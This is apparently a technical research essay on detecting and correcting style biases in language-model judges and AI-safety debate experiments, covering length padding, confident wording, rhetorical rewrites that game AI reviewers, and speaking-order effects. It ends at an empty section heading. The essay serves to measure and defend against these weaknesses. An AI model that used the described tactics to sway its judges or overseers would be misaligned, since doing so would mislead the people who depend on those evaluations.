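Dubois and colleagues tested their length correction by asking six models to answer AlpacaEval's instructions in three ways: normally, as concisely as possible while including the necessary information, and with as much detail as possible. They compared the win rates before and after the correction.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed |
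|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's gap between concise and detailed answers shrank from 41.4 percentage points to 9.7. Across the models, the spread of the three win rates fell from 25% to 10% of their average. But the gap for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only narrowed from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's widened from 5.4 to 6.2. The correction roughly doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rates, so its gap shrank relative to them even though it grew in points.

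The test shows that developers gain less from asking a model for longer answers once the correction is applied. It can't show whether the correction is the right size, because the models wrote new answers for each prompt, and the more detailed answers may also be better. GPT-4 Turbo's remaining gap of 9.7 points could be length bias that the correction missed or a real difference in quality. Mixtral's gap of 0.2 points could mean that the correction was the right size, or that it removed credit for better answers. Padding an existing answer avoids this ambiguity because its points stay the same. The test also produced only average win rates, so it doesn't show how often individual verdicts flipped.

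*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) tested a different adjustment that limits how much formatting can change a judge's scores. The judge, QwQ-32B, scored models on an automatic version of Arena-Hard. The adjusted scores varied less and had an 88% correlation with the original judgments, which the paper takes as evidence that the adjustment kept most of the useful information.

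That correlation is a weak check on content. It shows that the adjusted scores still depend on what the judge read, but some of the agreement may come from the judge's formatting preferences, which also affect the original scores. Drawing scores closer together also reduces the effect of every edit, whether to style or content, as halving the log-odds did in the first table. A direct check would damage the content of some answers and compare how much of the resulting score shift remains after adjustment with how much of the shift from formatting remains.

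## Checking that the content stayed the same

The padding test in the previous section attributes the whole change in the verdict to length, which is right only if padding added nothing but length. Suppose a rewriting model also adds a small extra reason, so that padding raises side A's log-odds by 0.6 instead of 0.5. Dividing by the change in proportional length, 0.33, gives a coefficient of 1.8 instead of 1.5, and the adjustment then removes some of the credit that the argument earned for its content.

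Two versions of an argument have the same content if they make the same claims with the same strength and give the same reasons for them. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for calibrating language-model judges, distinguishes two ways a rewrite can fall short. It may accidentally change what the judge is supposed to assess, or change an aspect of style other than the intended one. Both add error to the measured difference, and the amount depends on the kind of edit. A test can tolerate this error if it is small compared with the effect of the intended change.

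### Reformatting

Reformatting is the easiest edit to check because it can keep every word. A program can strip the headings and list markers from both versions and confirm that the remaining text is identical. But layout can also expose the structure of an argument, as in this case:

> The amendment allows subletting if the landlord agrees in writing. The tenant asked for permission on 4 May. The tenant may therefore sublet.

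The argument has no premise stating that the landlord agreed. A judge may miss this gap in a paragraph but notice it in a numbered list, where the conclusion comes directly after the request. If reformatting turns the verdict against the argument, the judge has probably read it more carefully, and an adjustment that cancelled the shift would restore the judge's original mistake.

Questions with known answers can help tell the two reactions apart. If the judge just likes lists, a list should help correct and incorrect arguments about equally. If lists make arguments easier to follow, they should help sound arguments and hurt those with gaps.

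### Padding

Padding is harder to check because new sentences have to say something. Take the sentence "No later clause changes this" from the lease argument. A rewriting model might expand it like this:

> The later clauses cover rent, repairs and notice, so none of them changes this.

This gives a judge who hasn't read the lease a reason to believe the claim by telling them what the later clauses are about, even though it looks like filler.

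Language models add content without being asked. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a model that added new information to a reviewer's text when told only to polish it. The prompt didn't explicitly ask the model to preserve the content, but asking for that doesn't guarantee it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter and to change nothing else. One answer listed smaller sizes among the advantages of solid-state drives. GPT-4o lengthened the answer and then shortened it again, and in the process added that the drives were ideal for compact devices.

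Shortening can instead delete a reason, and it can bring other changes too. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied what language models do when asked to improve arguments. The models shortened the texts, but also used longer words, merged sentences and made the arguments more persuasive and coherent.

The safest way to pad an argument is to repeat its sentences word for word, as *BabelJudge* does. Repetition can't add a new reason, but it reads clumsily, and the judge may react to that as well as to the length.

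### Added confidence

Added confidence is the hardest edit because the strength of a claim is part of its content. Suppose that only one party signed the amendment to the lease, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies. A debater writes:

> The amendment probably does not apply, because only one party signed it.

If a style edit replaces "probably" with "certainly", it turns a fair statement into a false one. A judge is then right to trust the argument less, and trusting it more is a mistake about content as well as style.

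Adding confident wording is safer when the original claim has no hedge and the evidence settles it. For example, adding "clearly" to "Clause 12 forbids subletting" doesn't make a true claim false, since "clearly" mostly expresses the writer's attitude.

For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and told Claude Opus 5 to make the wording more or less confident without changing the scope, evidence or meaning of any claim. Language-model reviewers consistently gave the more confident versions better reviews.

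One of the paper's examples shows how hard the instruction is to follow. The original passage says that papers in different styles also differ in content and quality. In the confident version they "invariably" differ, which a single exception would disprove, and in the cautious version they only "tend to".

The usual automatic measures barely change in response to such edits. The cautious rewrites raised hedges from 1.5 to 13.6 per thousand words, yet their semantic similarity to the originals was 0.998 out of 1. Many sentences were unchanged, which keeps this score high. AlignScore, which measures factual consistency, was lower at 0.895. It rose to 0.935 when Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed the hedges and their opposites, such as "clearly", so the added hedges explain some but not all of the shortfall. The researchers consider these results evidence that the rewrites preserved the content.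 The scores rule out wholesale changes, but they can't show that every claim kept its strength.

A change in claim strength also gives a judge a legitimate reason to change its verdict, because a stronger claim is harder to support with the same evidence. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim. When a rewriting model made the claims more cautious, all 11 judges became more likely to call them supported, by 2 to 6 percentage points for claims the evidence supported and 2 to 9 points for claims it refuted.

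In one example, "46.6% of participants" became "approximately 46.6%". If the table showed 46.9%, the original would be false and the cautious version arguably true. Some of the shift in judgments could therefore come from sound reasoning that weaker claims are more likely to be true, and some from a bias toward cautious wording. The size of the shift alone doesn't show how much of it is bias.

### Rewriting twice

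A rewriting model often makes unrequested changes, such as correcting spelling, even when it keeps the content. Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to cancel the effect of these changes when measuring how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a text, such as its length.

Let $W$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, let $R(y)$ be the score of answer $y$, and let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that gives it the attribute value $w$. The naive method compares the average scores of the $n_1$ long and $n_0$ short answers in a dataset:

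$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1} R(y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0} R(y_i)$$

If the long answers are also better, this difference includes their quality. The single-rewrite method compares each answer with a rewritten version of itself, which for a long answer gives

$$\hat\delta_{\text{single}} = R(y) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

The method is still unfair if the model tidied the text while shortening it, because only the rewrite benefits from the tidying. The double-rewrite method lengthens the shortened answer again and compares the two rewrites:

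$$\hat\delta_{\text{double}} = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

If an answer is short, RATE first lengthens it and then shortens the result. The estimate is still the long rewrite's score minus the short rewrite's score, and RATE averages these differences over all the answers.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so a model is as likely to correct spelling when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. The other is that these changes add a separate amount to the score. Write the score as $g(W) + h(\xi)$, where $\xi$ stands for the features that the rewriter may disturb, and $g$ covers length and everything that stays fixed. With $\xi'$ for those features after a rewrite, the expected differences for a long answer are

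$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta_{\text{single}}] = g(1)-g(0)+h(\xi)-\mathbb{E}[h(\xi')]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta_{\text{double}}] = g(1)-g(0)+\mathbb{E}[h(\xi')]-\mathbb{E}[h(\xi')] = g(1)-g(0)$$

The double rewrite isolates the effect of length because both texts have been through the rewriter. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the average is unbiased and converges to the true effect as the number of answers grows.

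### Typos in film reviews

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They then planted typos only in the reviews that did start with a vowel. In one example, GPT-4o rewrote such a review to start with a consonant, then rewrote it again to start with a vowel:

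| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite method gives an estimated loss of 2.0 points for the vowel, but the reward model was penalising typos that GPT-4o had corrected. The double rewrite gives a difference of zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added typos to more words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

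A single rewrite did better when Reber and colleagues estimated how length affects a sentiment classifier, which should respond only to whether a review is positive. As they made the positive reviews in the dataset longer on average, the naive estimate moved far from zero. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards. The second rewrite therefore matters most when the rewriter repairs flaws in the original texts.

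### How much length bias remains

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. The researchers suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also tested a reward model from NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to remove several biases from an earlier model, including a preference for length. The improvement was smaller under RATE than it had appeared, partly because the earlier model had less length bias to remove. The new model may also have started to penalise complexity.

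Length may still affect judges despite these results. GPT-4o sometimes added information when it lengthened an answer, so RATE measured the effect of GPT-4o's lengthening, including any information it added. If a reward model rewarded the new information but penalized the filler, the two effects could partly cancel.

The same method can check the coefficient in a style adjustment, with the judge's log-odds in place of the reward model's score. The analyst asks a model to lengthen one side's argument, then to shorten the result, and has the judge read the debate with each version. With $d$ for the log-odds of the edited side with the longer version minus its log-odds with the shorter one, and $\Delta z$ for the difference in the style feature, the estimate is

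$$\hat\gamma_{\text{RATE}} = \frac{\text{average of } d}{\text{average of } \Delta z}$$

Suppose the opponent wrote 300 words and the two versions have 450 and 300. The proportional length difference is 0.2 for the longer version and 0 for the shorter. If the judge's log-odds differ by 0.3 on average between the versions, the coefficient is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. If the regression on ordinary debates gave 3.0, subtracting the full length effect it estimates would probably over-correct.

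### Where the assumptions fail for arguments

Spelling corrections don't depend on whether a rewrite lengthens or shortens an argument, but changes to its reasons often do. Lengthening tends to add reasons, and shortening tends to remove them. If the short version lacks a reason that the long version contains, the difference between them includes the value of that reason, so $\hat\gamma_{\text{RATE}}$ is too large.

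RATE's own examples include changes of this kind. GPT-4o made a description of a criminal justice degree more negative by saying graduates are "unable to" do what the original said they are "able to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The score presumably fell partly because the negative version is wrong about the degree. In another example, the first rewrite turned a list of recommended rap artists into a list of "criticisms", and the second turned it into a list of "praises", which did not restore the original claim.

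Added confidence has the same problem. If one rewrite changes "probably" to "certainly" and a second changes it back, the two versions make different claims. The second rewrite can't cancel that difference because it reverses the claim along with the tone.

The assumption that unrequested changes add a fixed amount to the score is also doubtful for debates. An extra reason may decide a debate if the opponent has no reply to it, but add almost nothing if the opponent has already refuted it. Working in log-odds helps with part of this problem, because a constant effect on the log-odds looks uneven in probabilities. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds moves a judge from 50% to 62%, but from 95% only to 97%.

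RATE also needs the judge to react similarly to length in the rewriter's prose and in the debaters' prose. One can look for differences between the two kinds of prose by having the judge read the original and the twice-rewritten version, which should have the same length. If the average verdict differs, the rewriter has changed something other than length. This wouldn't invalidate the double-rewrite estimate, which is designed to cancel such changes, but it would show that relying on a single rewrite is unsafe.

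### Six kinds of rhetoric in peer review

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, a study of peer review from August 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues dealt with unrequested changes by making every edit in two opposite directions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 4,080 rewrites of 120 anonymised ICLR submissions. In 2,880 of the rewrites, the models changed only one of six aspects of the rhetoric, always starting from the original. Five language models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites under a standard and a strict prompt.

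The table shows the average change in a paper's overall rating from the same reviewer's rating of the original. Ratings went up to 10.

| What the rewrite changed | Change when increased | Change when reduced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 |
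| Prominence of the contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

Making technical language more formal produced a gain of 0.142, but making it plainer also produced a gain of 0.034, so some of the first gain may come from rewriting itself. Testing only the formal direction would have led us to attribute the whole 0.142 to formality. Subtracting one gain from the other removes any effect that the two directions share, much as the double rewrite does.

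Results also depended on which model did the rewriting. When Li and colleagues asked the models to increase all six aspects at once, the average rating rose by 0.376 with Opus 4.8 but by only 0.033 with GPT-5.5. An experiment that used only one of these models could therefore have found a substantial effect or almost none.

Papers that a reviewer had first rated low tended to score higher after rewriting, and papers it had rated high tended to score lower. Li and colleagues note that part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. For the same reason, an analyst who padded only losing arguments would probably see them improve even if padding had no effect.

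The study is less thorough about content. The rewriters had instructions to preserve methods, reported values and findings while changing how the paper presented them. A program checked that they had kept items such as citations, code and links to figures, but the design didn't require each sentence to keep its meaning. The three largest differences in the table concern evidence, novelty and breadth, which are closest to what a paper claims. Vocabulary, which is furthest from it, made almost no difference. Reviewers may have rewarded assertive rhetoric, or the rewrites may have changed the claims. Editing in both directions can't distinguish these explanations, because broader and narrower claims differ in content as well as style.

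### Checking a set of edits

Simple programs can reject the worst edits. *DynaCF* (2026), which trains reward models to rely less on superficial cues, discards edited answers that share too few words with the original and, for some kinds of question, those that lose a number. But an edit that deletes "not" from "the tenant may not sublet" would pass both checks, so they can only be a first filter.

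A claim-by-claim comparison is more reliable. The checker lists every claim and reason in each version and records how strongly the text states it. Suppose an edit meant to add confidence and length turns the lease argument about the amendment into this:

> The amendment certainly does not apply, because only one party signed it and the landlord never saw it.

| Claim or reason | Original | Edited | Result |
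|---|---|---|---|
| The amendment does not apply | Probably | Certainly | Stronger |
| Only one party signed it | Stated | Stated | Same |
| The landlord never saw it | Absent | Stated | New reason |

The two texts share most of their words, so a similarity score would probably be high, but the edit fails the comparison twice.

A language model can do much of the checking if people check a sample. In the study of polished peer reviews, two human annotators and a Gemini model judged whether 50 polished texts contained new content. The model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Using a different model from the one that wrote the edits is safer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two models grade its rewrites to reduce dependence on a single judge, but one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites.

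Human raters should compare the versions without knowing the judge's verdicts or what the experimenter hopes to find. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters independently read 40 abstracts, each beside two rewrites labelled A and B at random. They were looking for recurring habits of style, but raters could use the same set-up to check whether either text makes a claim that the other lacks, or states one more strongly. Including a few pairs whose content was deliberately changed would show whether the raters notice such changes.

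Wu and colleagues had 282 rewritten claims checked by four researchers in language processing, who judged 81.8% of them consistent with the originals. The raters' agreement was low by Cohen's kappa, at 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.71. Wu and colleagues conclude that the raters agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

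Changes in content can affect the average shift even when they are uncommon. If 18% of the edits add a reason worth 1.0 in log-odds, the average shift rises by 0.18, more than a third of the 0.5 that padding added in the lease example. The analyst should therefore report the shift for all the edits and separately for those that every rater called equivalent. If the two figures differ much, changes in content probably account for part of the effect.

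Using several rewriters shows whether a result depends on one model's habits, and ordinary paraphrases show how much rewording alone affects it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer flipped in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased the text instead, 14.1% flipped, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They recommend comparing an edit with paraphrases that change about as many words, since larger edits tend to have larger effects. A padding test can make the same comparison if the paraphrase keeps the original length.

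The verdicts can also help find content changes that the raters missed. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits benchmarks by rewriting their questions, looks for questions that several models answered correctly in the original form but wrongly in both rewrites, since a rewrite that drops necessary information should cause more than one model to fail. In a debate test, an edit is worth rereading if it shifts several judges' verdicts much more than the other edits do. It may have added a new reason, although the judges could also have shifted together because they all prefer longer arguments.

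## Style tests on whole debates

The edits discussed so far change one argument at a time. In a debate, each side writes several turns, one side speaks first, and later turns answer earlier ones, so an edit to one turn can change how the judge reads the others.

### Word limits in early debate experiments

Length bias was already a problem in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotes that matched it exactly. In early trials, debaters won more often when they revised their drafts after criticism from another model, but the revised arguments were also much longer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge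 liked longer ones.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count, which the researchers took as evidence that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favours length. But the debaters wrote new arguments for each target, and a longer argument has room for more quotes from the story, which the judge can't see, so the extra evidence may justify some of the rise.

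Khan and colleagues then limited length instead of adjusting for it, asking for 100 words per argument and rejecting any under 70 or over 150. They also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Consultants got 300 words per turn so that judges read about as much in both set-ups. Human judges were more accurate with debate in every experiment that compared the two, although the word limits varied between experiments. Longer transcripts are therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of debate.

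That result concerns the total length of a debate, and one side can still write more than the other under a word limit. Arguments of 150 and 70 words have a proportional difference of 0.36, slightly more than the 0.33 between 600 and 300 words in the earlier example. With a length coefficient of 1.5, that difference adds 0.55 to the longer side's log-odds and raises its chance of winning an otherwise even debate to 63%. GPT-4 Turbo's arguments stayed close to 100 words, so most of the gaps were probably much smaller.

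### Replies to an edited turn

Suppose side A writes that a lease amendment "probably" does not apply, and side B replies that even A is unsure. If a style edit changes A's "probably" to "certainly", B's reply becomes false. The judge may mark B down for misreading A, and the measured shift would then include that penalty as well as the judge's reaction to A's tone.

Editing only the final turn leaves no replies to deal with. After an earlier edit, the analyst can keep the existing replies or have the opponent write new ones. Keeping them measures how the judge reacts to style that nobody challenges. Having the opponent write new ones measures the effect on the whole debate, since the opponent may point out the padding or start padding too.

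These two measurements can require different corrections. Suppose padding adds 0.5 to A's log-odds when B's replies stay fixed, but a new reply pointing out the repetition lowers them by 0.3. In debates where opponents do reply this way, padding adds only 0.2, so subtracting 0.5 would over-correct.

### Sixty-eight detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested edits to whole debates on human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with published solutions. In each debate, one side accuses the true culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Participants read only the debate. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, one side accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels could have marked the bedroom carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose suit has large pockets.

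A debate has six turns. Each side gives a factual account of the case, then makes its accusation, then rebuts the other side. A language model edited debates by rewriting one side's accusation and rebuttal and leaving the other side's turns unchanged. There were four kinds of edit. Verbosity edits make the case longer, anchoring edits keep returning to a fact from the opening, jargon edits describe ordinary evidence in technical or legal terms, and fallacy edits use faulty reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.

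Liu and colleagues applied each edit to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, and wrote two variants each time. This produced 16 edited debates and one unedited debate per story, 68 in all. They analysed the verdicts of 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit. Of the participants, 72 judged an unedited debate and 297 an edited one.

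### The signed logistic model

The analysis uses one number, $X$, to record which side was edited. It is +1 if the edit was on side A, which always spoke first, −1 if it was on side B, and 0 if there was no edit. The probability that a participant chooses side A is then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{1-P(\text{A})} = \alpha + \beta X$$

Here $\alpha$ is the participants' leaning towards side A without an edit, and $\beta$ is the shift towards the edited side. Liu and colleagues estimated $\alpha = 0.448$ and $\beta = 0.366$. An edit on side A gives log-odds of 0.814, or a 69.3% chance that the participant picks A. An edit on side B gives 0.082, or 52.0%. The reported effect is half the gap between these probabilities:

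$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{logistic}(\alpha+\beta)-\text{logistic}(\alpha-\beta)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(69.3\%-52.0\%) \approx 8.6 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and p is 0.002. The estimates for the separate edits are much less certain:

| Edit | Shift towards the edited side | 95% interval | What changed besides the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | Added supporting reasons |
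| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | Moved the emphasis to one opening fact |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | Nothing intended |
| Fallacy | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | Weakened the reasoning |

All four estimates have the same sign, but each interval includes zero. A test comparing the edits found no significant difference (p = 0.956), so there is no evidence here that verbosity works better than jargon.

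The last column matters for a style adjustment. Jargon is the closest to a pure style edit. A judge who accepts a distorted version of the opponent's claim has made a mistake about content, and correcting for length or layout can't fix that. The pooled 8.6 points combine errors caused by style with errors about content.

The intervals also treat the participants as independent, although they judged debates about only four stories. The effect of such edits on new stories is therefore more uncertain than the intervals indicate.

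### A lopsided effect

The model assumes that an edit helps the first speaker as much as the second. The observed choices don't fit that assumption well:

| Debate | Participants | Chose side A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side A edited | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Side B edited | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

Editing side B raised its share by 21 points, from 29.2% in the unedited debates to 50.3%. Editing side A lowered its share by about 4 points. The 8.6-point effect is the average of these two changes and does not depend on the unedited share.

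With only 72 people in the unedited group, this pattern could be due to chance. A model with a separate rate for each group fits the published counts better than the signed model (p ≈ 0.05). If the difference is real, using one coefficient for both speakers would correct too much for the first and too little for the second.

### Debates selected by model judges

Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues showed every debate to six language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They kept an edited debate only if, compared with the unedited version, at least one model switched its verdict to the edited side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated the debate again.

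Even a useless edit can pass this screen. Suppose three of the six models pick each side in the unedited debate, and each model has a 10% chance of changing its verdict after any rewrite, whatever the style. The edit passes if the three models that already pick the edited side all stay there (a probability of $0.9^3$, or 73%) and at least one of the other three switches (27%). About one useless edit in five would pass, so it would take about five regenerations of a debate on average to get a pass.

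The human result is still valid, because the participants gave fresh verdicts on the debates that passed. But the 8.6 points come from edits chosen because they had moved a model judge, so the average edit of these kinds probably has a smaller effect. The models' verdicts can't measure the effect at all, because every debate in the set had to show a shift towards the edited side.

A screen that requires only one of six models to change its judgment also hides differences between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the same verdict on every version of two of the stories, including all 32 edited ones. It needed no correction for the edits to those two stories, however they affected the other models.

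### Padding with a new reason

Liu and colleagues instruct the verbose side to add a second reason to its accusation and another to its rebuttal, with supporting facts. The 11.1 points therefore include the value of those reasons. Checks of content preservation are meant to catch this problem.

One participant's explanation suggests that they may have been responding to the extra reason rather than to the length of the argument. In a verbose version of *The Diamond Necklace*, this person sided with Colonel Barrow's accuser because the colonel's large pockets offered a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet. The pockets are the second reason for suspecting the colonel in the material prepared for the debates.

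The opponent can't respond to the added reason because its turns are the same as in the unedited debate, though an unchanged turn may happen to contain an answer. For example, the main reason prepared for the colonel's innocence was that he had handed over his coat on arrival and so couldn't have used its pockets. Each side's rebuttal also replies to a fixed summary of the other's case, not to its actual wording. This avoids the false reply in the lease example, but it also prevents either side from objecting to padding or pointing out that a technical term adds nothing. The proposal for debate relies on such replies to expose bad arguments.

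Some of the data suggest that an opponent who replied and named the tactic might lead more judges to discount it. Participants who correctly identified the edited side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others (p = 0.014). But participants answered the questions about bias after their verdicts, and someone who has just voted against a side may be more willing to call it biased. Nearly half of the people who read an unedited debate also reported noticing bias. Testing the idea requires running the same edits with opponents who can respond.

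### Who speaks first

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unedited debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which Liu and colleagues describe as balanced, but the order never changed within a story. The 63% and 41% therefore come from different stories, and some of the gap may reflect differences in how hard the cases were.

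There is some evidence that participants favored the first speaker because of the speaking order. In the unedited debates, they chose the first speaker 75% of the time in the two stories where that side was right and 68% of the time in the two where it was wrong. The six model judges picked the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the same debates, which suggests that participants were not just responding to a better case. However, four debates are too few to be sure, and people and models may react differently to order.

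The simplest remedy is to judge every debate in both orders. Let $\ell_1$ be the log-odds of one side when it appears first and $\ell_2$ its log-odds when it appears second. If appearing first adds a fixed amount $a$ and appearing second subtracts it, then

$$a = \frac{\ell_1-\ell_2}{2}, \qquad \text{log-odds without the order effect} = \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{2}$$

If a side gets 80% when it appears first and 60% when it appears second, its log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. The order effect is half the difference between them, 0.49. Averaging the two log-odds removes this effect and gives a verdict of 71%.

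Khan and colleagues showed every debate to their model judges in both orders. This was easy because both debaters wrote each round at the same time, so neither turn in a round answered the other. If the speakers take turns, the second can reply to the first. Swapping their turns would then put some replies before the arguments they answer, so the debaters have to run the debate again in the other order.

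The order effect can be much larger than a length effect. Khan and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 Turbo was more than 98% confident in its answer and reversed it after the swap. Confidence of 98% corresponds to log-odds of 3.9, while a length coefficient of 1.5 adds only 0.5 for a side that writes twice as much as its opponent. In such a case, an accurate length correction would barely change the verdict, and the judge would still be choosing by position.

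### Fitting an adjustment to edited debates

An analyst could use debates like those of Liu and colleagues to fit a style adjustment. Their model treats an edit as either present or absent, so the analyst first has to measure how much the edit changed the style. For verbosity, the outline of the debates gives a rough figure. An ordinary side writes three sentences of accusation and five of rebuttal, while a verbose side writes five and seven, for totals of 8 and 12. If all sentences are equally long, the proportional difference in length is 4 out of 20, or 0.2. Dividing the verbosity estimate of 0.475 in log-odds by 0.2 gives a length coefficient of about 2.4.

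That figure leaves out the opening turns. If each opening had ten sentences, the totals would be 22 and 18, the proportional difference would fall to 0.1, and the coefficient would double to 4.75. The analyst can include the openings or leave them out, but has to do the same when fitting the coefficient and when adjusting verdicts. Otherwise the correction would be doubled or halved. In this case the coefficient would be too large either way, because it includes the effect of the added reasons.

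With an order term, the adjustment for side A, the first speaker, becomes

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{adj}}}{1-p_{\text{adj}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{raw}}}{1-p_{\text{raw}}} - \hat a - \hat\gamma^{\top} z$$

where $\hat a$ comes from debates judged in both orders. The $\alpha$ in the signed model can't replace it, because $\alpha$ also includes any difference in strength between the cases that the first and second speakers had to make.

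Each participant in Liu and colleagues' study picked a side once, so there are no individual probabilities to adjust. The confidence ratings are a poor substitute, because participants who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. The analyst can instead adjust the share of participants who chose each side. With a language-model judge that gives probabilities, the analyst could adjust each verdict and compare the verdicts before and after with a paired test.

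The analyst can check the result by fitting the coefficient on three stories and testing it on the fourth, leaving out each story in turn. If the correction is the right size, side A's adjusted share should be the same whichever side was edited.

After the adjustment, side A's share should also match its share in the unedited debates. Subtracting the pooled coefficient of 0.366 from the edited side's log-odds brings side A's share to 58% when A was edited and 59% when B was. These two shares almost have to agree, because the coefficient was estimated from the same data. But side A's share in the unedited debates was 71%, a difference that comparing only the edited debates would have missed. The 71% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a larger unedited group would show whether the adjustment or the small sample caused the difference.

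### When average accuracy hides the effect

Participants were right in 37 of the 72 unedited debates and in 153 of the 297 edited ones. Both figures come to about 51%, so someone who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the edits did nothing.

The edits mattered, but they helped the right side about as often as the wrong one. The table below shows the split implied by the published counts, assuming that the culprit's accuser was the edited side in about half of the edited debates, as Liu and colleagues planned. The last column removes the gap by shifting each group's log-odds by 0.35 away from the edited side.

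| Edited side | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Accused the culprit | 60% | 52% |
| Accused the innocent suspect | 43% | 52% |
| Both groups together | 51% | 52% |

A perfect correction would remove a 17-point gap but leave average accuracy almost unchanged, so an analyst looking for higher accuracy would reject it.

In the experiment, the honest and dishonest sides used these tactics equally often, but real debaters might not. If the dishonest side used them in 80% of the debates and the honest side in the other 20%, raw accuracy would fall to 46%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 57%. The adjusted verdicts would be 52% accurate in both cases, so the adjustment would raise accuracy in the first case and lower it in the second, for the same reason that a length adjustment hurts when the longer side is usually right.

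### Debaters that change during training

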